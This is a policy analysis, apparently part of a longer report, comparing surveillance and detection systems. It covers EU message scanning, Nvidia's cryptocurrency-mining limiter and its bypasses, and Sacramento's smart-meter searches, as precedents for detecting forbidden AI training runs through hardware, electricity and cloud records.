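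The 2021 exemption required companies to publish how much data they had processed, how many cases they had found and how often their software was wrong. In its first evaluation, in December 2023, the Commission found that companies had reported in different ways and that national governments' figures were incomplete. It could not reach a definite conclusion on whether the scanning was proportionate. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, cites a representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft as saying that the Commission's more recent assessment gives no clear answer either.

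Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo are the only companies that scan under the exemption at present. A rule could require all five to report in the same format, but even perfect reports on flagged messages would not be enough to calculate a false positive rate, which also requires the number of innocent messages scanned. The detection rate would also remain unknown, because nobody knows how much abuse the software misses.

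### Searching everyone or searching suspects

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on privacy only if they are necessary and proportionate to their aim and leave the essence of the right intact. In 2015, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates that essence. The Council's own lawyers consider it unlawful to scan private communications without suspicion. Meister reports that they also objected to the 2026 compromise on voluntary scanning because it still involved a general search of people's messages, but saw no problem with scanning public content.

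Supporters can rightly reply that a company is not a public authority, and that in hash matching a machine compares codes and no human sees the messages that don't match. But the law exists to permit the searches, and their results go to the police. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, says that mass surveillance does not become compatible with the rule of law just because providers do it voluntarily. A court may have to decide. *Streit um Chatkontrolle* (Rath, 2026) describes an almost forgotten lawsuit that challenges scanning without suspicion and might now succeed.

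Parliament would replace general scanning with compulsory, judge-approved searches of specific users for known material only. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and fail in court. The scientists support Parliament on this point and compare general scanning to "installing a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes". By 2 December more than 650 people had signed their letter, the fifth of its kind since 2023, according to Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*.

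Most governments want something much broader. At least nine favour voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that netzpolitik.org published. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only searches for known images. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. Child-protection groups agree, and a coalition of them asked in December 2025 for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse.

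The governments also have a serious objection to Parliament's plan. They doubt that it would work in practice, because the police already have other tools for investigating suspects, such as requesting their data from providers. Searching only suspects' messages would do nothing for a child whose abuser nobody suspects, while general scanning can lead the police to someone they have never heard of. This is the best argument for general scanning. False reports are one of the harms of scanning, but they do not refute this argument.

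According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish campaigners had found over a thousand videos of child abuse on TikTok. This is a weaker argument for scanning private messages than for scanning in general, because TikTok mainly hosts public videos, which companies can search without reading anyone's private messages.

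The two positions leave some room for compromise. Parliament's orders could also cover groups under concrete suspicion, such as the members of a particular chat group. According to the Council presidency's note on the September talks, reported in Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), some governments might accept search plans, later review, and searches limited to parts of a service or, where possible, to individual users. But the presidency insists that such safeguards must not hinder or delay voluntary scanning. One idea under discussion by December was to combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous because adding further measures to mass surveillance is hardly a compromise.

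From the outside, a groomer's account looks like anyone else's, so a company has to search everybody to find unknown groomers. But a regulator looking for very large training runs can start with the few organisations that own enough chips.

### Whether the scope grew

Opponents of scanning predict that its use will expand to other purposes. The scientists' letter warns that governments could use such a system to spot spreading memes that criticize them. At a meeting with the Commission in July 2022, officials of the EU police agency Europol suggested that other areas of crime would also benefit from detection, according to minutes that the news site Balkan Insight published in 2023.

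The predicted expansion to other crimes has not happened so far. In more than five years, the EU has added none to the scanning rules. It has also dropped much of what the Commission asked for, including compulsory scanning of everyone's messages.

The rules have grown in duration instead. The 2021 exemption was supposed to last three years, but lawmakers have renewed it twice, and the Council wants to make it permanent. The attempt to make scanning compulsory and extend it to encrypted services came only ten months after the exemption was adopted. So there was real pressure to expand the rules, and others had to resist it, including the majority in Parliament, the governments that withheld their votes in the Council, and the Council's lawyers.

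That resistance worked much better against new scanners than against existing ones. Encrypted apps had no scanner, so supporters had to argue in public for building one, and they lost. Unencrypted services were already running scanners. When the legal basis for these expired, some companies kept scanning, and within four months the law allowed it again. This is only one case, but it fits the warning by Abelson and colleagues that a scanner, once installed, is easy to keep using.

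In a document leaked on 1 December, the Irish presidency proposes removing the express protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow companies to check messages on users' devices before encryption. Germany's refusal helped stop compulsory scanning in 2025, but Meister reports that Germany now argues for broad voluntary scanning in the negotiations, despite its government's public statements.

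## Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that detected when they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Mining was legal, and Nvidia chose to limit it on its own products, but the limiter is still a rare example of a detector for unwanted computations on a large number of privately owned chips. It did not report users to anyone, unlike the scanners in Apple's plan and the EU's proposal.

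Within a month of introducing the limit, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed it, and by May 2022 miners could download a program that restored full speed on at least some cards.

### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Ethereum's network paid people to solve computational puzzles, which graphics cards did well. In early 2021, a miner could earn about $15 a day with one RTX 3090, a top gaming card, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards in bulk, and gamers couldn't find them in stock. Nvidia was selling everything it could make, but it had a commercial reason to care who the buyers were, because miners had sold off their used cards after the previous mining boom and hurt its business.

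Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021 for its new RTX 3060. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia's Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the card's software would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50%. Miners could instead buy a separate line of cards with no display outputs, which they could not later resell to gamers.

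Halving the speed made mining less attractive without preventing it. Based on the earnings Smith and Cutress report, an unlimited RTX 3060 would have brought in about $6 a day and a limited one about $3. Before electricity costs, a limited card bought at its $329 list price would still have paid for itself in under four months.

### What mining looks like to a graphics chip

A mining program combines data from the network with a trial number and computes a hash, a number of fixed length that looks random. If the hash is below a target, the miner can add the next block of transactions and gets paid. Otherwise the program changes the trial number and tries again. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

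Ethereum's hash function, Ethash, starts and ends with a short burst of arithmetic. In between, it reads from 64 random places in a large table in the card's memory, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MagTracer*, explain. This makes memory the bottleneck, which was meant to stop specialised mining chips from dominating. Each read fetches 128 bytes, so one hash needs 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. The RTX 3060's memory can deliver 360 billion bytes a second, which allows

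360 × 10^9 / 8,192 ≈ 44 million hashes a second.

Miners reported 46 to 50 MH/s, which is possible if the memory runs somewhat above its standard speed. A mining card therefore spends much of its time waiting for memory, and repeats the same cycle of arithmetic and reads for days. The miner can't change the cycle, because the network pays only for hashes from this exact function.

### How the limiter worked

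A computer's operating system controls a graphics card through software called a driver. The card also stores firmware. If the limit had existed only in the driver, miners could have removed it by altering the driver. Nvidia said that "a secure handshake" between driver, firmware and chip prevented this, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

Nvidia has said little about how the handshake worked. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, offers an educated guess about a revised version from that spring. The chip probably contained eFuses, tiny links that nobody can restore once the factory burns them. With certain eFuses burned, the chip would work only with recent firmware, the firmware only with recent drivers, and those drivers would help impose the limit. The chain of checks would then start in hardware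 that the owner could not rewrite.

The detection rule is also largely unknown, but outside tests give some clues. In tests by the Chinese site Expreview, reported by TechPowerUp, the first RTX 3060s started mining at about 40 MH/s and then slowed down, while the revised card ran at about 21 MH/s from the start. The early driver may therefore have needed to monitor the computation for a while before identifying it. The limiter also slowed Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with an algorithm nearly identical to Ethereum's, but some other currencies ran at full speed, so it seems to have detected something close to Ethash rather than mining in general.

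Smith says the software also checked how the owner had installed the card, for example whether it was connected to a monitor. A card without a monitor is more likely to be in a mining rig, but it might also be in a scientist's server. Nvidia has not disclosed how much weight it gave these signs or how often the rule was wrong in the company's own tests.

### How the limit failed

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. In March, Nvidia published a test driver that "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed the limit in some configurations. Cards could then reach about 50 MH/s, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that copies were already easy to find elsewhere.

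Smith and Cutress had warned in February that miners needed to hack only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060. Miners did not have to hack any, because the driver without the limit was a genuine Nvidia product. The handshake presumably worked as designed, but it could confirm only where the driver came from, not whether it still contained the limit.

Nvidia could not fix the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the faulty driver. It changed new RTX 3060s, shipping from mid-May, so that they would not work with that driver. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was also extending the limit that month to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would have "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. The revised RTX 3060 got no new label.

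In the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, cards with the limiter made up over 80% of Nvidia's shipments of its then-current generation of gaming cards, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this as a sign that most cards had gone to gamers, but shipment figures don't show who bought the cards. The separate mining cards brought in $266 million that quarter, well below the $400 million Nvidia had expected.

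Later in 2021, third-party mining software restored limited cards to about 70% of their original speed. An RTX 3060 Ti that mined at 60 MH/s without the limiter and 30 MH/s with it reached 41 MH/s with the software, according to RedShark News' *Crypto miners bypass Nvidia Lite Hash Rate limiters*. In May 2022, software from the mining company NiceHash restored full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports 117 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti, up from 85–88 MH/s, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

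Two weeks later a new Nvidia driver restored the limit. An RTX 3060 with this driver mined at only 25 MH/s, compared with 46 when fully unlocked, according to Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*. But owners could keep their old driver. Gamers who did so could miss improvements for new games, but people who only mined would lose almost nothing.

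On 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining to validate transactions. About a month later, Nvidia removed the limiter with another driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test in which the update raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed at mining Ethereum Classic from 75 to 103 MH/s.

### Whether innocent programs slowed down

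There appears to be no documented case of the limiter slowing an ordinary program by mistake. In October 2021 Puget Systems, an American workstation maker, compared two RTX 3070s that were meant to be identical except for the limiter. It ran six programs for video editing, rendering and photogrammetry, which builds maps and 3D models from photographs. The limited card was no slower in any of them. It was slightly faster, perhaps because individual cards vary.

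This is good evidence about common professional software, and gamers compare their cards' speeds so often that a widespread slowdown in games would almost certainly have been noticed. The evidence is weaker for unusual programs. Puget Systems did not test AI training, or scientific programs that read memory at random, which would probably look the most like Ethash. A scientist whose program ran slowly might also have blamed the code rather than the card.

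Such a mistake would usually only have delayed the owner, so a higher false positive rate is acceptable for a limiter than for a system like Apple's, which could lead to a report to the police.

### Detecting miners who hide

Security researchers study a related problem called cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine on other people's computers. Many of their detectors use performance counters, which are built into processors and count events such as memory reads. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 kinds of event while two laptops mined 11 currencies and performed 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, games and molecular simulations. Their best classifier was at least 99.9% accurate on both laptops, and five seconds of readings were enough for nearly perfect results. It also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs absent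 from its training data, because all Bitcoin mining programs have to compute the same function.

However, a profile from one processor model was useless on another, so a detector for general use would need data from every model. The sample was also small. The 550 recordings of innocent tasks produced no false positives, but even if they had all been independent, that result would not rule out a false positive rate of about 0.5%. They came from only 11 tasks, so the true rate on unfamiliar software could be much higher.

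Counters in the main processor can also miss mining on a graphics card. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, 2023) found that a detector with 96% accuracy failed when the mining moved to the graphics card. Adding readings from the card raised accuracy to 99.86%.

Xiao and colleagues detected mining without using software, by attaching a magnetic sensor costing about $3 to the outside of a computer and measuring the field from the graphics card's power lines. Mining produced a distinct signal that was absent during AI training, 3D graphics and physics simulation. The signal disappeared when they removed either the arithmetic or the memory reads from Ethash. On 14 models of graphics card, the detector found over 98% of mining on average and wrongly flagged less than 0.7% of other activity. At those rates, if one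 card in a thousand were mining secretly, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

Simpler detectors do worse. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes a program that looks for constant, heavy use of a graphics card and its memory. It caught eight of ten mining set-ups but missed two that disguised their steady load. It also flagged one of five innocent programs, a benchmark that tests a computer's speed. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but the false alarm shows that a lawful program can look like mining from the outside.

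Gangwal and colleagues argue that any extra work that hides the mining also reduces the hash rate and therefore the profit. This argument is persuasive for criminals who mine for money, but the lost computation would deter a government or company much less if it wanted one forbidden AI model and could spare a third of its chips.

A larger difference between cryptojacking and a forbidden computation is that the owner of a hijacked computer is the victim and wants the detector to work. That owner will attach a sensor or grant the administrator rights that counter-based detectors need, according to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025). Someone running a forbidden computation on their own machine would have a strong reason to remove the sensor. Nvidia's limiter had to work against the machine's owner in this way, and its results were far worse than those in the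 laboratory.

### Slowing a computation instead of reporting it

The limiter applied to every buyer of an affected card, without requiring any prior suspicion, but it was not pervasive surveillance. The check could run on the owner's computer, so Nvidia did not need to know who was mining. There was no database of suspects to leak or for the police to request. This protects privacy much better than any system that sends out reports.

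A regulator using the same design would get no warning if owners quietly disabled their limiters. Nvidia learned of its limiter's failures because miners discussed them publicly, which people hiding a crime would avoid. Slowing a forbidden computation also does not prevent it, because a training run at half speed can still finish in twice the time, or in the same time on twice as many chips.

Mission creep is possible even without reporting, since a manufacturer that can slow one computation can try to slow others. Nvidia added the limiter to more cards but kept its original target, and removed it when that target disappeared. A later card for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090D, may have had a broader limiter. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* describes restrictions on mining and some AI work that start after three seconds, but the claim relies on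 one forum user's post.

A limiter for AI training could put more of its checks in the chip, as supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms (functions built into chips that report on, prove or limit their use) propose. That might prevent another accident like the March driver, but designers would still have to work out what the limiter should look for. Ethereum miners all had to compute one fixed function, whereas AI developers can change a model's structure, number format or training method and still get a useful result. Researchers have built classifiers for AI training in general, such as the one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Nvidia wanted to slow all Ethereum mining on the affected cards, but a limiter for forbidden training runs would also have to spare lawful ones, which may differ from forbidden ones only in size.

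## Sacramento's search of household electricity data

Every computer uses electricity, and a power company can measure how much without installing anything on the computer. For about ten years, police in and around Sacramento, California, used electricity records to look for illegal cannabis farms, whose lamps stay on for most of the day. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned power company, searched the smart-meter readings of 650,000 customers and gave police more than 33,000 tips. These figures come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose lawyers sued SMUD and the city. In November 2025 a judge ruled that SMUD had broken a state privacy law.

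### How the search worked

SMUD had replaced over 600,000 old meters by 2012, with help from a $127.5 million federal grant for modernising the grid. A person usually read each old meter once a month. The new ones record a home's electricity use at least every 15 minutes and send it to SMUD by radio several times a day, according to EFF's *First Amended Writ of Mandate and Complaint*. Such readings can show when people sleep, shower or go away.

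The arrangement with the police began around 2014. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes its most recent form. About every three months, a civilian employee of the police asked SMUD for a list of all customers in certain zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the previous month. SMUD sent back names, addresses and monthly totals. The employee removed homes outside the city, and SMUD then searched the remaining customers' readings for 12 or 18 hours of heavy use a day. Growers commonly give mature cannabis plants 12 hours of light a day and young ones 18.

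Customers whose total was between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh generally got a letter warning that their property might contain an illegal cannabis farm and giving them 30 days to correct any violation. If they did not reply, the police usually asked SMUD for newer figures. Above 8,000 kWh, officers generally skipped the letter and investigated, for example by looking at the house from outside, but they needed a warrant to search it.

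The city says the police never asked for or received the detailed readings. Similarly, under Apple's plan for scanning photos, software would have checked everybody's uploads and staff would have seen only the matches. In both cases the search covered many more people than the results did.

### A threshold that kept falling

In 2014 the police asked for homes that used 7,000 kWh a month. The form says "7 Kwh or more", but an average home uses that much in about six hours, and SMUD evidently understood that the police meant 7,000. By 2015 the usual level was 5,000 kWh. In April 2017 an officer asked for everything above 4,000, although some later requests went back to 5,000. These figures come from a table of requests in EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), which the city accepted as accurate. The final level, which the city says it set in 2022, was 2,800 kWh, 60% lower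 than in 2014.

The city's explanation, that growers bought more efficient equipment to avoid detection, is plausible. Ten traditional 1,000-watt lamps, on for 12 hours a day, use 3,650 kWh a month. LED lamps of around 600 watts can replace them and use about 2,190 kWh. If the rest of the house uses 900 kWh, about average for an American home, the total falls from 4,550 to 3,090 kWh. A threshold of 4,000 kWh would catch the house with traditional lamps but miss it with LEDs, while a threshold of 2,800 kWh would catch it with either.

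But a lower threshold also catches more people who aren't growing cannabis. The original threshold was nearly eight times the average home's use, while the last was about three times. One SMUD analyst admitted to using 3,500 kWh in the previous month, according to EFF. An officer who set a minimum of 5,000 kWh in May 2016 also encouraged SMUD to find more suspects, saying it could "go lower to capture more and still almost guarantee a grow".

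The police were looking for cannabis farms throughout, so this was not mission creep in the strict sense. But a closely related change occurred: as the threshold fell, it took less to make a household suspicious. The purpose of the meters also changed, because SMUD installed them to run the grid and its analysts later searched the readings for the police. Those analysts worked in a unit that protects the company's revenue, for example from electricity theft.

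In November 2016 California's voters allowed any adult to grow six cannabis plants at home. The following year Sacramento introduced penalties of $500 for each plant above six, which the police could charge to a landlord who knew nothing about a tenant's plants. EFF says the penalties came to nearly $100 million in two years. The police gave fires and violent crime as their reasons for starting the searches, but a city that collects such sums also has a financial reason to continue them.

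### The people it flagged

Nobody appears to have published a false positive rate for the programme. The city points to an expert's finding that nearly 97% of investigations into illegal cannabis farms began with SMUD's data. That figure measures how much the police relied on the data, not how many of the 33,000 tips were right, since a police force that looks for farms mainly in electricity records will find most of its cases there. SMUD also failed to keep much of its correspondence with the police, which makes the tips harder to check now.

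There is good evidence that many tips were weak. SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. EFF's complaint quotes one of them telling the police that a list included customers "that have never had a grow pattern". It also describes an elderly woman who kept her lights on because she felt unsafe, and customers who were mining cryptocurrency. In one exchange it quotes, an officer complained to an analyst that "everything we send out is garbage" and asked for a better target, and the analyst replied with three addresses. These examples are one side's selection from nearly 100,000 pages of documents, so they show the kinds of mistake the programme made but not how common each was.

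SMUD sometimes presented its guesses as fact. In June 2016, it sent the police a list of 222 addresses in four zip codes and labelled all of them as "growing".

Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, has a spinal cord injury. He charges an electric wheelchair at home and has to heat or cool the house almost constantly because his body cannot regulate its temperature well. He says in his sworn statement, the *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), that two sheriff's deputies came to his gate in May 2020 and demanded to search his home. One said that SMUD had reported his high electricity use, and accused him of growing marijuana. When Nguyen asked for a warrant, the deputy put a hand over his holstered gun, called him a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. SMUD at first denied disclosing his data, then admitted it a few days later.

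A few years earlier, two deputies had also come without a warrant. One pushed Nguyen aside, searched the house and found nothing. EFF believes this visit also followed a tip from SMUD, but the evidence is weaker.

The deputies worked for Sacramento County, which made its own requests to SMUD and was not a defendant. Police in the nearby cities of Elk Grove and Rancho Cordova also asked for lists. The City of Sacramento sent most people a letter first, which would have spared Nguyen an armed visit, but it did so only for people its own police were investigating.

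According to EFF's complaint, 86% of the penalties in the two years before September 2019 went to owners with recognisably Asian names. *Sacramento Uses Smart Electric Meters To Spy on Residents* (Tuccille, 2025) quotes *The Sacramento Bee* as reporting the same percentage and adding that Asians were 18% of the city's residents. The 86% is a share of penalties for cannabis that the police said they had found, not the share of Asian households among the tips. It doesn't distinguish biased selection from differences in who owned the houses where people grew cannabis.

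EFF has more direct evidence of bias. An analyst called one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", where "4k" meant 4,000 kWh of electricity use. EFF also alleges that an analyst left out homes in a mostly white neighbourhood, and that a police officer deleted the non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. SMUD (2025) responded that the plaintiffs had "all but abandoned" their discrimination claims, and the judgment contains no finding on them. Still, the allegations show a weakness of any such system. Even if the same kWh threshold applies to everyone, someone has to choose whom to visit when it flags more people than the police can reach, and that choice can be biased.

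### What counts as an investigation

California law prohibits a publicly owned utility from sharing a customer's electricity data unless another law requires it. One exception covers a police request "relative to an ongoing investigation". SMUD had printed those words on the form it gave the police, so every request for a whole zip code was labeled as part of an investigation.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang, who had called the programme "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code" at the hearing, rejected this in her order of 20 November 2025. She held that the police were not conducting an ongoing investigation when they regularly requested data about all customers in many zip codes, without any report or other evidence of a crime, in the hope of finding signs of one. On this reasoning, the police need some evidence of a particular crime before they ask for the data, and a general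 interest in enforcing the cannabis laws is not enough.

According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), she also rejected SMUD's other defences, including its claims that it owned the data, that customers had consented, and that it had a free-speech right to search its records.

The city had argued that there was no other effective way to find the farms early. If the police waited for neighbours to complain, the fires, violence and chemical leaks they wanted to prevent would often have happened already. European governments defend general scanning of messages in much the same way. The argument is serious, but the judge was interpreting a statute that makes no exception for effective searches.

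The claim against the city failed. The privacy law restricts what utilities may disclose, and the city argued that it places no duty on whoever requests the data, which the law's wording supports. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) therefore orders only SMUD and its chief executive to stop supplying lists by zip code when there is no ongoing investigation. The police may still ask for these lists, though they had sent no request since November 2024.

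The court also dismissed the claim that the programme was an unreasonable search under California's constitution. The city had argued that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the total amount of electricity a utility delivers to their home. EFF objects that the court overlooked the main problem, which is that SMUD searched the detailed readings on behalf of the police and told them its conclusions. EFF is right that the monthly totals were only part of the search, because the police could not have learned from a monthly total which homes had a 12-hour pattern.

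SMUD said it would "happily comply", and it seems not to have appealed. California's longest deadline for an appeal, 180 days after judgment, passed in July 2026. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, so a utility elsewhere in the state could still try the same defence. Challenging it would be expensive. EFF and its co-counsel spent more than four years and about 2,200 hours on this case, and asked the court to make SMUD pay them about $2.1 million.

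### Heat and electricity under the US Constitution

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is the leading Fourth Amendment case on detecting what is inside a home from its energy use. Federal agents in Oregon suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis. From a car on the street, they pointed a thermal camera at his home and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used the scan, tips and his electricity bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

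The Supreme Court ruled five to four that using the camera was a search and that the agents should have gotten a warrant first. The government argued that the camera had only measured heat leaving the house. The majority replied that a powerful microphone also only picks up sound leaving the house. The ruling covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home which the police could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

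Officers would therefore need a warrant to search for AI hardware in a home by its heat, and to get one they would need some other reason for suspicion, so they could not scan every house on a street with a thermal camera. This protection could weaken, because thermal cameras that attach to a phone now cost a few hundred dollars and a future court might decide that they are in general public use. *Kyllo* concerned a home, and American courts give industrial premises less protection.

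*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) is closer to the Sacramento case. Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity company and installed meters that recorded use every 15 minutes. Residents who objected could not get an ordinary meter. A federal appeals court held that collecting the readings was a search because they reveal what happens inside a home. It also rejected the argument that residents had given up their privacy by sharing the readings with the company, since a household has little choice about using electricity.

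Naperville still won because the court found the search reasonable. The city collected the readings to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and its policy was to give them to the police only with a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

A programme that searched every home's readings for AI hardware would lack most of what made Naperville's meters lawful, because it would use the data to find lawbreakers, as Sacramento did. But the Naperville decision binds federal courts in only three states, and the California judge's rejection of the constitutional claim shows that courts can disagree about similar data. A warrant for the readings of a single address, based on evidence such as a delivery of AI chips, would be much easier to justify legally.

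### What AI hardware would look like on the meter

The energy a machine uses is its power multiplied by the time it runs, and an average month has 730 hours. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts (kW) when busy, so in a month of continuous work it uses

10 kW × 730 h = 7,300 kWh.

A high-end gaming card that draws 575 watts uses about 420 kWh in a month of continuous use (0.575 kW × 730 hours). The figures below for homes and businesses are rough American averages, and the two businesses each occupy 2,000 square feet.

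| | kWh a month |
|---|---|
| One gaming card, running continuously | 420 |
| Average home | 900 |
| Small office | 2,000 |
| Sacramento's last threshold | 2,800 |
| Eight-chip server, running continuously | 7,300 |
| Small restaurant | 7,500 |

The server uses about as much electricity as eight homes. Nearly all of it becomes heat, and an air conditioner might need another 2,400 kWh a month to remove that heat. Even without cooling, an average house with such a server would use 8,200 kWh a month, which exceeds both Sacramento's original threshold and the 8,000 kWh above which the police skipped the warning letter. In a restaurant, the server would double the electricity use, but a total of 15,000 kWh is normal for a somewhat larger restaurant. A regulator who knew only monthly totals could notice the server in a house but easily overlook it in a business.

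The gaming card adds a little under half of an average home's electricity use. A cold month or an electric car can add as much, so monthly totals are practically useless for finding a forbidden computation on a single card.

Detailed readings would help detect the server because it would add a nearly constant 10 kW day and night, whereas heating follows the weather and a car charges for a few hours. Sacramento's filter for 12- and 18-hour patterns would miss the server, but SMUD could have searched for a constant load instead. That would be a small change to the software, which is why such a system is so open to mission creep.

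Most of the flagged homes would still be innocent. Suppose that 10 of SMUD's 650,000 customers had a forbidden server and that one in a thousand of the others had an equally high and steady load, perhaps from mining cryptocurrency. A search that found all ten servers would also flag about 650 other customers, so only about 1.5% of the flagged customers would have a forbidden server. Meter data doesn't show whether a computer is doing a training run, inference, mining or a weather simulation. Power readings from the chip contain more detail, but they require access to the machine.

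There is also little reason to search homes for very large training runs. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, an eight-chip server performs about 10^23 FLOP in a year. It would need ten years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 for a new model and a thousand years to reach the 10^26 in California's law. A typical modern American house has a 200-amp, 240-volt supply, which provides at most 48 kW, enough for four such servers and almost nothing else. Household readings would be relevant only to much lower limits, such as the treaty's cap of 16 H100s on unregistered clusters. Two servers would reach that cap and use 14,600 kWh a month.

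More efficient chips would cause the same trouble as LED lamps did in Sacramento. If a new chip does twice as much arithmetic per kWh, a training run of the same size uses half as much electricity, and the regulator has to lower the threshold to keep detecting it. The electricity use of innocent homes would not fall as much, so more of them would exceed the threshold. Owners could also hide the load from the utility by generating their own power, but this is expensive. A constant 10 kW load would take roughly 50 kW of solar panels, several times what a normal house has, and large batteries.

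In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided a suspected cannabis farm on an industrial estate in Sandwell, near Birmingham. People had been visiting the unit at all hours, officers could see wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. Mining is legal in Britain, but the operators had tapped the mains supply and stolen thousands of pounds' worth of electricity. The heat and heavy power use were real, but the police could not have determined from either what the machines were doing. Because the stolen electricity bypassed the meter, a search of billing records like Sacramento's would probably have missed the unit.

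## Recognising AI training from chip readings in data centres

An electricity meter can show that a building contains a lot of hardware, but not what the hardware is computing. AI chips record more detailed readings, called telemetry, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Data centres already use telemetry to find faults. A workload classifier is a program that uses it to predict what kind of computation a chip is doing. In June 2026 two researchers reported a classifier that could tell AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

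That is good enough to be useful, but far from enough to prove a violation. Its usefulness depends mostly on which jobs a regulator tests, and cloud companies already have records that could narrow the choice.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power help enforce AI rules the way banks help enforce rules on money laundering. Banks check who their customers are, keep records, report suspicious transactions and sometimes refuse service. A cloud company would record how much computing each customer uses and compare it with what the customer has declared. If the law required it, the company would also cut off violators.

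Cloud companies already have much of the information needed to recognise AI training. Their billing records show which chips each customer rented and for how long, and customers can hardly falsify these records. For maintenance, the companies also record power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. They have names, payment details and internet addresses too, although customers can fake many of these. They normally do not see customers' code or data.

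Billing records alone can rule out most customers. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, though Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000. A customer who rented a hundred chips for a month did about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of that threshold, so nobody needs to inspect what they ran.

The arrangement is weaker when an AI developer owns its data centre, because the developer then keeps the records that might incriminate it. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspections by the regulator.

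### Rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, according to *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (Lu, 2025).

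The rule appears to have stalled. It rested partly on President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and Lu still called it a draft that autumn. A different American rule, from January 2025, introduced a "Know Your Customer" form, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). But that form is for chip manufacturing and doesn't cover people who rent chips in the cloud.

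The 2024 proposal was also poorly suited to finding forbidden training runs, because it would have required identity checks on every foreign customer, including people renting a single small server, while leaving out American customers who could train the same models. Heim and colleagues would check customers at home and abroad, but only those with access to enough chips for the largest runs. These would be few, and mostly large companies, so the checks could be thorough without affecting many people.

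### A classifier for training

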